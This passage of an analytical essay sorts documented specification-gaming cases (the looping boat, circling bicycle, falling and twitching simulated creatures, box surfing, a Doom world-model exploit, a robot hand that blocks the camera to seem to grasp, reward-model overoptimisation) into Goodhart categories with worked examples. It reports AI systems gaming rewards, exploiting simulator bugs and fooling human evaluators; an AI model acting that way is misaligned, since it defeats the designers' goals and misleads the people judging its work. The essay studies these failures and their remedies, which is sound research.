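The ordinary region is harder to judge, because OpenAI does not report checking the relationship it assumed between score and goal. A boat that gets further along the course passes more targets, so points are presumably a fair guide to progress. They may be a poor guide to speed, since among players who all finish, one who swerves to collect every target could easily come in behind one who ignores them. If the goal is strictly to win, the score may have been a bad proxy from the start, and none of the four labels would apply. If the goal is to get round the course in a reasonable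 time, the score did track the goal in the ordinary region and could later stop tracking it.

The sampling test suggests that the boat race is not a case of causal Goodhart. Any score higher than a normal run can earn must include points from targets the boat hit more than once. Keeping only the random runs with such scores would therefore select boats that never finish, or that finish late because they circled first. But an untrained agent would almost never time its circles well enough to score that high, so the test needs an enormous sample. The more useful fact is that the agent left the scoring process unchanged and took the boat into unfamiliar conditions, which makes the case extremal under the convention for such cases.

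### Why the loop wins

Designers often build a proxy so that the behaviour they want gets the highest value. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar point out that following the racetrack is only a local maximum of the score, meaning it scores higher than similar behaviours. Circling is the global maximum, and to reach it the agent has to leave the situations for which the designer chose the reward.

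An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the course takes 300 seconds and has 30 targets worth 10 points each, with no bonus for finishing. A clean run to the finish earns 300 points. In the lagoon, three targets reappear every 6 seconds, so a boat that circles there for 300 seconds clears them 50 times and earns 1,500 points. Most small changes to the clean run lose points, because a boat that drifts wide misses a target and one that turns back too early finds none. The boat gains points only if it completes a well-timed circle.

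The real gap was much smaller than this, since the agent beat the human average by only 20 per cent. Its score was not extreme as a number. What was unusual was the situation, in which a boat hit targets that it had already hit. Records of boats that pass each target once say nothing about what a second visit pays, however carefully somebody studies them, and for this reason regime change fits better than model insufficiency. (Reading the rules of the game would have helped more than studying the records.)

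### The causal reading

In human play, progress along the course brings the boat to more targets, which produces points, and closer to the finish. Points and finishing are correlated because progress causes both. The agent collects points without making progress, much as the student who copies homework gets the right answers without learning. On this reading, the agent has intervened on the number of targets hit, so the case is causal Goodhart.

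Krakovna and Kumar's definition of causal Goodhart seems to cover the boat race, since the number of circles in the lagoon affects the score without going through the goal. But their examples of what an agent might change are narrower: the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback data, the parameters of the agent's observations, and the status of a shutdown button. These are all parts of the setup around the agent, and the boat changed none of them. The narrower reading is more useful for sorting. Nearly every exploit raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, so the wider reading would put most of the catalogue into the causal category.

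Comparing runs with equal scores could distinguish the two readings. In the invented game, a boat that races for 150 seconds earns 150 points and gets halfway round the course, while a boat that circles earns 150 points in 30 seconds and makes no progress. The comparison would need recordings of players who were not chasing points and versions of the agent saved throughout training. If the agent made as much progress as the players at ordinary scores, and fell behind only at scores that no normal run can reach, the case would be extremal. If it already made much less progress at ordinary scores, the problem would be its route rather than its high score, and the causal label would seem to fit better.

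The choice between the labels matters less to a designer here than it might. OpenAI suggests three remedies, and the first, training the agent to imitate human players, works under either label. Nearly all humans try to complete the course, so an imitator would stay in the ordinary region and make progress. The second is human feedback on the agent's runs, and a very small amount might have been enough. The third is to infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI warns that an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is no big deal even where the stakes are much higher. That would be another extremal failure, but in the inferred reward.

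A reasonable verdict for the boat race is extremal by regime change, with the causal reading noted as an alternative and the ordinary region marked as inferred. (Whether the agent is itself an adversary is a separate dispute.)

### A bicycle and a soccer robot

Agents circled before the boat race. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes a passage from the paper in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

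The bicycle is easier to analyse than the boat. Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained on each stretch towards the goal, and the goal is far away. Then

M = net progress + distance ridden away.

A bicycle that goes straight to the goal never rides away from it, so its reward equals its progress. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, each lap brings the bicycle 100 metres closer and takes it 100 metres back, so ten laps earn as much as a kilometre ridden straight at the goal. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's form for model insufficiency, M = G + G′, with the distance ridden away as the error G′. Carefully studying the ordinary region could have exposed the error, because a learner wobbles, so any record of its riding would include short stretches away from the goal that carried no penalty. Krakovna and Kumar put specification gaming under regime change, so their rule would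 put this case there instead.

A causal label is also harder to defend for the bicycle. An untrained rider that manages to stay upright turns a lot, so even a modest random sample would include rides that move towards the goal a lot but end up little closer to it.

The catalogue's soccer robot received a reward for touching the ball, and learned to reach it and vibrate against it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs the reward for scoring goals. If a goal earned 100 points and a touch earned 1, a robot that touched the ball five times a second would earn the value of a goal every 20 seconds. In ordinary play, a touch usually means that the robot has reached the ball and can do something with it, but a vibrating robot gets hundreds of touches from reaching the ball once. This looks like regime change, but the objection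 from the boat race could apply here too, because possession normally leads to both touches and goals, and the robot multiplies the touches without gaining more possession.

Secondhand accounts of these cases sometimes change the reward. In the slides from Brown University, the bicycle earns a bonus for balancing, and it circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The behaviour is the same as in Randløv and Alstrøm's experiment, but the proxy is different. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that helps an agent learn to solve the task. In OpenAI's account, the targets were the only source of points. Someone sorting these cases should take the proxy from the earliest source they can find.

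### Why shaping rewards create loops

Designers use shaping rewards because the reward for completing a task can be too rare to learn from. An agent that moves at random may never reach the goal, and so never learn that reaching it is rewarded.

Klassen shows the danger with a bicycle on a short line of positions that leads to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now adds 2 points, and a step back still subtracts 1. The bicycle can therefore step forward and back, ending where it started with 1 more point. A hundred such pairs earn as much as reaching the goal, and the bicycle can still collect the 100 afterwards, so the best policy under the new reward is to put off arriving for as long as possible.

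Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Klassen's example has no discounting, so γ is 1, and the potentials along the line are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back gives (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same total as before the designer added anything.

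The same cancellation works for any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as the path gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount from a given start and cannot change which policy is best. (Without discounting, the argument needs every run to end in the same final state.) Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

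Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any shaping reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form.

A designer still has to choose the potentials. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. Using it would make learning easy, but nobody knows it in advance, so a designer can use a rough estimate instead. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential there is minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left.

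In the boat race, a designer could let the potential rise by 10 points at each target along the course. A boat that circled back would lose the points it had gained, so circling in the lagoon would earn nothing overall. But the boat would then have no incentive to race either. Potential-based shaping adds hints without changing which policy is best under the original reward, so it can't repair a reward that leaves out the goal. According to OpenAI, the game gave no reward for finishing, so the designer would have to add one first.

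### A measured rise and fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for cases where optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each task they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from it. For each proxy they then computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal for that proxy, and tracked the true reward. The true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

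We can't use that figure to estimate how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random. The drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and the peak came later with closer proxies. Agents that discounted the future heavily had smaller drops. The number of states made no significant difference.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drop geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function has a constant slope across it. Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward rises too, as long as the slopes of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually optimisation reaches a face and has to continue along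 it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

We can illustrate this with the invented boat race if we describe a policy only by how the boat spends its 300 seconds. Racing earns 1 point a second and circling earns 5. Suppose the untrained boat spends 10 per cent of the time racing, 10 per cent circling and the rest drifting.

| Stage of optimisation | Racing | Circling | Score | Course covered |
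|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 10% | 180 | 10% |
| No drifting left | 23% | 77% | 1,220 | 23% |
| Best for the score | 0% | 100% | 1,500 | 0% |

At first, the boat drifts less and spends more time both racing and circling, so it gets further round the course. Once it no longer drifts at all, it can score more only by circling more and racing less.

In this picture, following the course is not even a local maximum, because a racing boat that spends a few seconds in the lagoon instead of on the course already scores more. When the score has a constant slope over a convex solid, any local maximum is also a global one. Krakovna and Kumar's description therefore holds only if "similar behaviours" are those that differ slightly in steering, rather than in how the boat divides its time.

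The simplified race still supports their verdict. Suppose somebody sampled divisions of time uniformly at random, without training anything. As the score increased, the average share of the course covered would rise to 50 per cent at 300 points, the most that racing alone can earn, and then fall steadily to zero at 1,500. Because the fall appears under selection alone, the simplified case is extremal.

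The usual remedy for extremal cases, limiting how far to optimise, worked in the experiments, but at the expense of some true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably prevents the drop in true reward if the designer can set an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it often stops too soon. On average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of task.

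OpenAI's account of the boat race reports only the trained agent's results and has no curve of this kind, so it is unclear whether the agent learned to race and then stopped, or headed for the lagoon almost from the start. If it never raced, the only evidence that score and progress were ever correlated would come from human players.

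## Exploits of simulated physics

In the boat race, the score was the only proxy that could fail, because nobody wanted the agent to steer a real boat. Many other catalogued cases come from physics simulators, which calculate how bodies move and collide so that researchers can train or evolve a design without building it. In these cases, the score is a proxy for what the designer wants, and the simulator is a proxy for the real world. The right Goodhart category often depends on which proxy failed.

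### Separating the two errors

Suppose somebody built the winning design and measured it in the real world by the same score. If R is the result, the gap between proxy and goal splits into two parts:

M − G = (M − R) + (R − G).

The first bracket is the error from the simulator, and the second is the error from the score. If a simulated swimmer scores 10 for speed, a real copy would score 2, and the designer would rate that copy's swimming at 1, then the simulator accounts for 8 of the 9 points between the simulated score and the designer's rating. Such numbers are rarely available in real cases, but a person sorting the examples can usually guess whether R would stay high or drop sharply for a real copy.

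*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives reward hacking and model exploitation separate formal definitions. In reward hacking, two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In model exploitation, the reward stays the same and two models of the environment produce the opposite rankings. The paper proves that model exploitation can always be redescribed as reward hacking, because whenever a simulator ranks two policies wrongly, some mistaken reward function would rank them just as wrongly in the real environment. Some reward hacking can't be redescribed as model exploitation. If a designer rewards the wrong one of two buttons, and nothing but the button matters, no mistake about how the world responds could explain the error. A sorter can therefore always describe a simulator exploit as the result of a bad score, which is a reason to ask about R instead.

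*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, draws nearly the same line between imprecise objectives and weak environments, but it classifies some cases by how the researchers fixed them. In one, agents that were supposed to command StarCraft II armies left the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI took over and fought well, so the agents' rewards went up. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so the case was classified under weak environments. Dharna and colleagues say it would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had added a penalty instead. But either fix would have worked on the same behaviour, and the choice between them mostly shows what was convenient to change.

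### Creatures that fall over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the main source for older cases. It contains 32 first-hand anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, chosen from 90 submissions. Two of its groups, "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", roughly match the two proxies. In unintended debugging, a search exploits bugs in a simulator or in hardware.

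Karl Sims's falling creatures belong to the first group. In 1994 Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

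A real tower would fall over too, so R stays high and the flaw is in the score. The error grows with the creature's height, as a rough calculation shows. If a rigid pole topples without sliding, its centre moves horizontally by half the pole's height. Over ten seconds, a pole h metres tall therefore averages h/20 metres per second. That is 0.05 metres per second for a creature 1 metre tall, which hardly matters, but 1.5 metres per second for one 30 metres tall, which is about walking pace.

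Tall creatures that score well by falling over are an example of extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency. The speed gained from falling is the error term G′, which is small for short bodies and large for tall ones. Watching a few short creatures topple could have exposed this error. Causal Goodhart doesn't fit, because a random sample of bodies would already include tall ones that score well by falling. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before its movement counted.

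In a later experiment, a patched score failed in the same way as the original. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were motionless towers. He then switched to measuring how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures now grew a long pole with a heavy "head", kicked off and turned upside down, which raised their scores nearly tenfold without a jump. Both scores contain an error that grows with body height, so both are cases of model insufficiency.

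### Simulators pushed past their range

Sims's swimming creatures would do much worse in real water. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances the motion in small time steps and treats the speed and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when motion was fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts to gain energy from these errors and travel at unrealistic speeds.

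Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge, which fails in very strong winds, is a natural comparison. On that comparison, the twitching is regime change, and this is a reasonable label for someone who has only the anecdote. The arithmetic of the Euler method makes it less certain. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring, without friction, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that takes about six seconds per swing gains 1 per cent more energy each second. A part that swings ten times as fast gains about 170 per cent. The error is present in slow motion too, and a careful check of the energy there would have revealed it. Strictly, then, the twitching is model insufficiency, much like the polynomial without its higher-order terms. The case is extremal under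 either reading.

Robert Feldt's aircraft-landing programs are a cleaner example of regime change. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on them. He expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, and such numbers can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 65,535 to 0. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero and scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

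Studying forces below the limit would not have revealed a trend towards this error. But the boundary between the regimes is a level of force, not a score. A truly gentle landing and an overflow can both score perfectly, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model separates the regimes by the value of the metric, M. Someone sorting such a case therefore has to look at the states that produced the high scores.

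Lehman and colleagues' groups don't always match the two proxies. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model and the next results broke another physical law, they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues file this under misspecified fitness functions, but the low-energy goal was sound. Real atoms in that arrangement would not have a low energy. The force model was both score and simulator, and it failed as a simulator at distances where it was not accurate, so the example counts as regime change.

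Using real hardware removes only the simulator's error. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz wave. The best circuit was instead a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond measurement to score almost perfectly. Here M and R are the same, so the failure comes entirely from the score. Regime change is again plausible, since a steady output indicated a working oscillator only if no steady signal came in from outside.

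### Does a physics bug make a case causal?

Two rules in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* could apply to physics bugs. Specification gaming is classified as extremal, and exploiting an implementation flaw as causal. A bad integrator or an overflow is a flaw in the environment's code, which Krakovna and Kumar count as part of the implementation. The twitching swimmers are therefore causal if classified by where the flaw is, even though they left the reward calculation intact.

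Their own example of an implementation flaw is a narrower case, a bug that lets the agent overwrite the reward. In a later article, Krakovna and colleagues also treat simulator bugs separately from tampering. They describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and they blame "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. They add that an agent in a sandboxed simulator can't affect its task specification, which would rule out tampering in most of these cases.

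The sampling test also supports the extremal label. If somebody generated random swimmers and kept the fastest, some of those kept would be twitchers. An evolutionary algorithm does much the same, but it also breeds from the survivors and repeats. By contrast, a program that deletes the files it will be compared with changes the record that produces its score, so a causal label makes sense there.

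The soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved are the hardest case in Lehman and colleagues' collection. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The search produced creatures with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the creatures used this free energy to vibrate across the floor.

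Here a creature's design affects how accurately the simulator measures it. The number of cells influences the score without going through real locomotion, which fits Krakovna and Kumar's definition of causal Goodhart. But the rule for choosing the time step stayed the same, and the creatures only shifted to designs for which that rule worked badly. The extremal label is therefore probably better, with the causal label noted as an alternative.

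Cheney's team added damping at the ground, raised the minimum size and adjusted the time-step calculation. Such repairs enlarge the region where the simulator is accurate, and they work whether the exploit is classed as extremal or causal. The researchers did not use the remedies suggested for extremal cases (limiting how hard they searched) or causal cases (redrawing the causal structure).

### A simulator learned from data

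The causal reading looks stronger when the simulator is a neural network. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a network on 10,000 recorded games by a player that moved at random, so that it would imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the simulator.

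In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it, but neither tactic works in the actual game.

This case is unusually well documented. The simulator was trained on recordings of random play, which define the ordinary region. *World Models* explains that policies that exploit the simulator visit states far from this training data, where the simulator is wrong. The case is therefore extremal. Model insufficiency fits better than regime change, since the simulator was a learned approximation and got details such as the number of monsters wrong even in ordinary play.

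The causal reading comes from another part of Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation. The controller received the simulator's hidden state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They say this lets the agent look for ways to manipulate that state directly. But the controller could change the state only through ordinary game moves, as any player does. Being able to read the state made the exploit easier to find but did not change the kind of failure.

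Ha and Schmidhuber also tested controllers in the actual game, so R is known here. Because the goal was to survive in that game, R equals G and all of the error comes from the simulator. They varied a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the simulator adds to its predictions.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
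| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player averages 210 in the actual game, so training at a temperature of 0.10 was no better than not training at all. At that setting, the simulator can't switch to the outcomes in which fireballs form, so the monsters never fire whatever the player does, and nearly every policy gets close to the top score. "Bad proxy" is therefore the right label for this result, while "extremal" is right for the actual exploit, the policy that extinguished fireballs.

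Adding randomness to the simulated game made its flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the game too difficult to learn from. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest running the trained controller in the real environment, recording what happens and retraining the simulator on that data. This would extend the ordinary region to wherever the controller goes.

Designers can't easily tell in advance how accurate a simulator has to be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over the usual sets of policies, any two models of an environment will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on every ranking or one of them ranks all policies equally. The paper also bounds how large these disagreements can get. If each step earns between 0 and 1, and the discount factor makes about 100 steps count, the maximum total is 100. When the simulator's probabilities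 are never off by more than 0.0001, two policies ranked in opposite orders can differ by at most about 1 point in each model. When the probabilities can be off by 0.01, the limit is about 50 points. The bound depends on the worst error in any situation, so high accuracy in typical play doesn't guarantee that the disagreements are small.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exposed flaws in both the score and the simulator. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams trained in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers got the opposite score. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge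 of the play area before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the fort. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move the box by holding on to it.

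Box surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator, since nobody could propel a real box this way. The movement rule is a fair substitute for pushing off with one's feet only while the agent is on the floor, so box surfing is regime change. The hiders also found that they could remove a ramp from the game by pushing it through the wall at a corner, if they got the angle right. This is also regime change, in the simulator's handling of contact.

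Endless running arose in early versions, where the space had no boundary and hiders learned to grab a wall or box and keep running away behind it. Real hiders in an endless field could do the same, so here R stays high and the fault is in the score. Staying out of sight indicated skilful hiding only while there was nowhere to run. Dharna and colleagues group this case with the environment exploits because the researchers both added walls and penalised agents for leaving. By the test used here, it is a failure of the score, like the falling creatures, although regime change describes it better than model insufficiency.

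Box surfing may not have been a failure. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six stages of strategy, and present those stages as evidence that competition can produce new skills. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported". Box surfing was a success if the goal was to show that agents keep finding new strategies, but not if the goal was to produce skills that would make sense in the physical world.

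### When the real world was never the goal

Feldt's programs had to stop an aircraft safely, so an overflow was a failure by any standard. Other simulated tasks have no real-world counterpart. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that played the Atari game Q\*bert and found a previously unknown bug. After the agent finished the first level in a particular way, the platforms blinked, the game did not advance, and the agent rapidly gained points. The best known score for such systems rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

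The Q\*bert program is the game itself rather than a simulation of it, so the agent's score in the program is its real score. If the researchers only wanted a high score, M equals G, and there is no Goodhart effect to sort. Krakovna and colleagues say that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent exploited a loophole. If the researchers wanted the agent to play through the levels, the case is extremal, and the flaw is in the score.

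Two studies of walking robots found similar behavior but classified it differently. Both searched for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how often each foot touched the ground, and the researchers assumed that a gait in which no foot touched the ground was impossible. A six-legged robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. A humanoid slid along on its hips in a version of its task that no longer stopped when it fell. Lehman and colleagues list the first as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, while Dharna and colleagues list the second as an exploit of a weak environment, even though they point out the similarity. Since both searches were meant to find unusual gaits, neither result needs a Goodhart label.

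## Policies that exploit a learned reward model

A learned reward model stands in for a person's judgement, much as a physics simulator stands in for the real world. Researchers train reward models for goals people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer. The policy then gets its reward from the model instead of a person.

### How a reward model learns

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. An annotator watched two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the one closer to the intended goal. The reward model, a neural network, looked at the screen and put out a number for each step. If r₁ and r₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model's prediction is

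P(annotator prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A clip that scores 1 point higher than the other has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the annotator's choices.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, estimates that 5,000 such labels take only about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. But a few thousand pairs of clips cover very little of what can happen in a game. The labels determine the network's scores only for screens like those in the clips. For other screens the network extrapolates, and nothing in its training corrects its errors. The policy is then trained to find the highest scores, so it is likely to end up in situations that the network scores too highly.

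It helps to split the error in two, as with simulators. If H is the judgement that a person would give after watching the behaviour, then

M − G = (M − H) + (H − G).

The first bracket is the reward model's error about the person, and the second is the person's error about the goal.

### The hand, the games and the arm

Krakovna's catalogue has examples of both errors. In the example from Christiano and colleagues' work, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The error is H − G because the reward model correctly predicted the people's judgments, which were wrong.

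The causal label fits this case better than most. A real grasp earns approval through the camera image, and the hand produced that image without grasping, much as copying produces right answers without learning. Krakovna and Kumar also list human feedback data among the things an agent might corrupt, as the hand did here. An extremal reading is also possible, because the camera was a fair guide for ordinary hand positions, and a large random sample would include a few where the hand blocks the view. The causal label is more useful to a designer because it points to the camera. More human feedback from the same angle would only have brought more approval, while a second camera would probably have solved the problem.

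In the Atari cases, agents learned to almost shoot a target or almost grab an item, again and again. The error is mostly M − H. Ibarz and colleagues told their human annotators to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, so a near miss should have earned nothing. In most of their experiments, the labels came from a program that read the game's true score, so H equals G. A near miss looks a lot like a hit, and the reward model apparently had too few examples to learn the difference. These cases are extremal, and model insufficiency is the more likely kind, as it was for the learned Doom simulator, because a network fitted to a few thousand comparisons is only an approximation even in the ordinary region.

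The robot arm case involves a simpler kind of reward model called a goal classifier. This network estimates from an image the probability that the task is done, and the robot's reward is the logarithm of that probability. According to the catalogue, an arm fooled such a classifier by moving into an odd position that was missing from its examples of failure. This is extremal Goodhart because, as *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) explains, a policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data and trick it into reporting success. The paper says that avoiding this requires examples of failure from the entire range of possible states.

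As a remedy, the robot occasionally shows its user the recent image with the highest estimated probability of success and asks whether the task is done. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, a common approach, did not work as well. The policy exploits only false successes, because it has no reason to visit a good state that the classifier wrongly rejects. Between 25 and 75 questions per training run were enough. This remedy also fits the label, since each answer extends the ordinary region in the direction the policy is moving.

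### A reward model with a known truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the goal G changed as optimisation of language models increased, which a single exploit can't show. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Its score, which they call the gold score, is the goal G by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model was a proxy M. This set-up removes H − G entirely, and Gao and colleagues mention the robot hand in a footnote as an example of what it leaves out.

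They optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. It is zero for an unchanged model, and the unit is the nat. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

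KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formulas for the average gold score use the square root of this, d = √KL. For best-of-n, the data fit

G = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning they fit

G = d(α − β ln d).

The starting model has a gold score of zero. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation bends the curve down. Both are fitted and can differ between the two methods and between reward models. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

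The fitted values appear only in plots, so the following example uses invented ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25. With 1,000 answers, KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 and d is 2.43. The gold score is then 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The peak lies at d = α/2β = 2, which takes about 147 answers, and the gold score there is α²/4β = 1. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

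These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of those listed. The first two answers alone would look like a clear case of Goodhart's law, but comparing the first with the last shows no sign of it because the gold score rose.

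### Which term belongs to which category

Unusually, Gao and colleagues discuss their own results in terms of the four categories. They start with the regressional model, in which the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy as long as the goal and the noise are both normally distributed. The measured gold scores rose and then fell, so either the noise was not normally distributed or the regressional effect was not the only one.

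"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects regressional Goodhart to α. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the paper interprets the difference between this slope and α as the regressional effect. It attributes the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the answers leave the range that the reward model was trained on as optimisation continues. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the paper interprets as greater robustness. It expects causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in its data, and it leaves out adversarial Goodhart on the grounds that its models are too weak for it.

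If the proxy score in the invented example rises by 1.4 for each unit of d, the shortfall splits as follows.

| Answers per prompt | Proxy score | Gold score | Shortfall read as regressional | Shortfall read as extremal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 4.43 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 2.50 |

The Goodhart category that explains most of the shortfall depends on the amount of optimisation. It is regressional for a light search, where noise in the proxy is the main cause, and extremal for a hard search, which mostly fails because it uses the proxy outside the range where it is accurate. This division is less clear in real data, since Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and a straight line did not fit it well.

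The labels also lead to a prediction about remedies. Suppose the developers cover the distance d by reinforcement learning in k equal rounds, and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

G = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain over a single round is βd ln k, which does not depend on α. Fresh labels should therefore reduce the extremal shortfall and leave the regressional one unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

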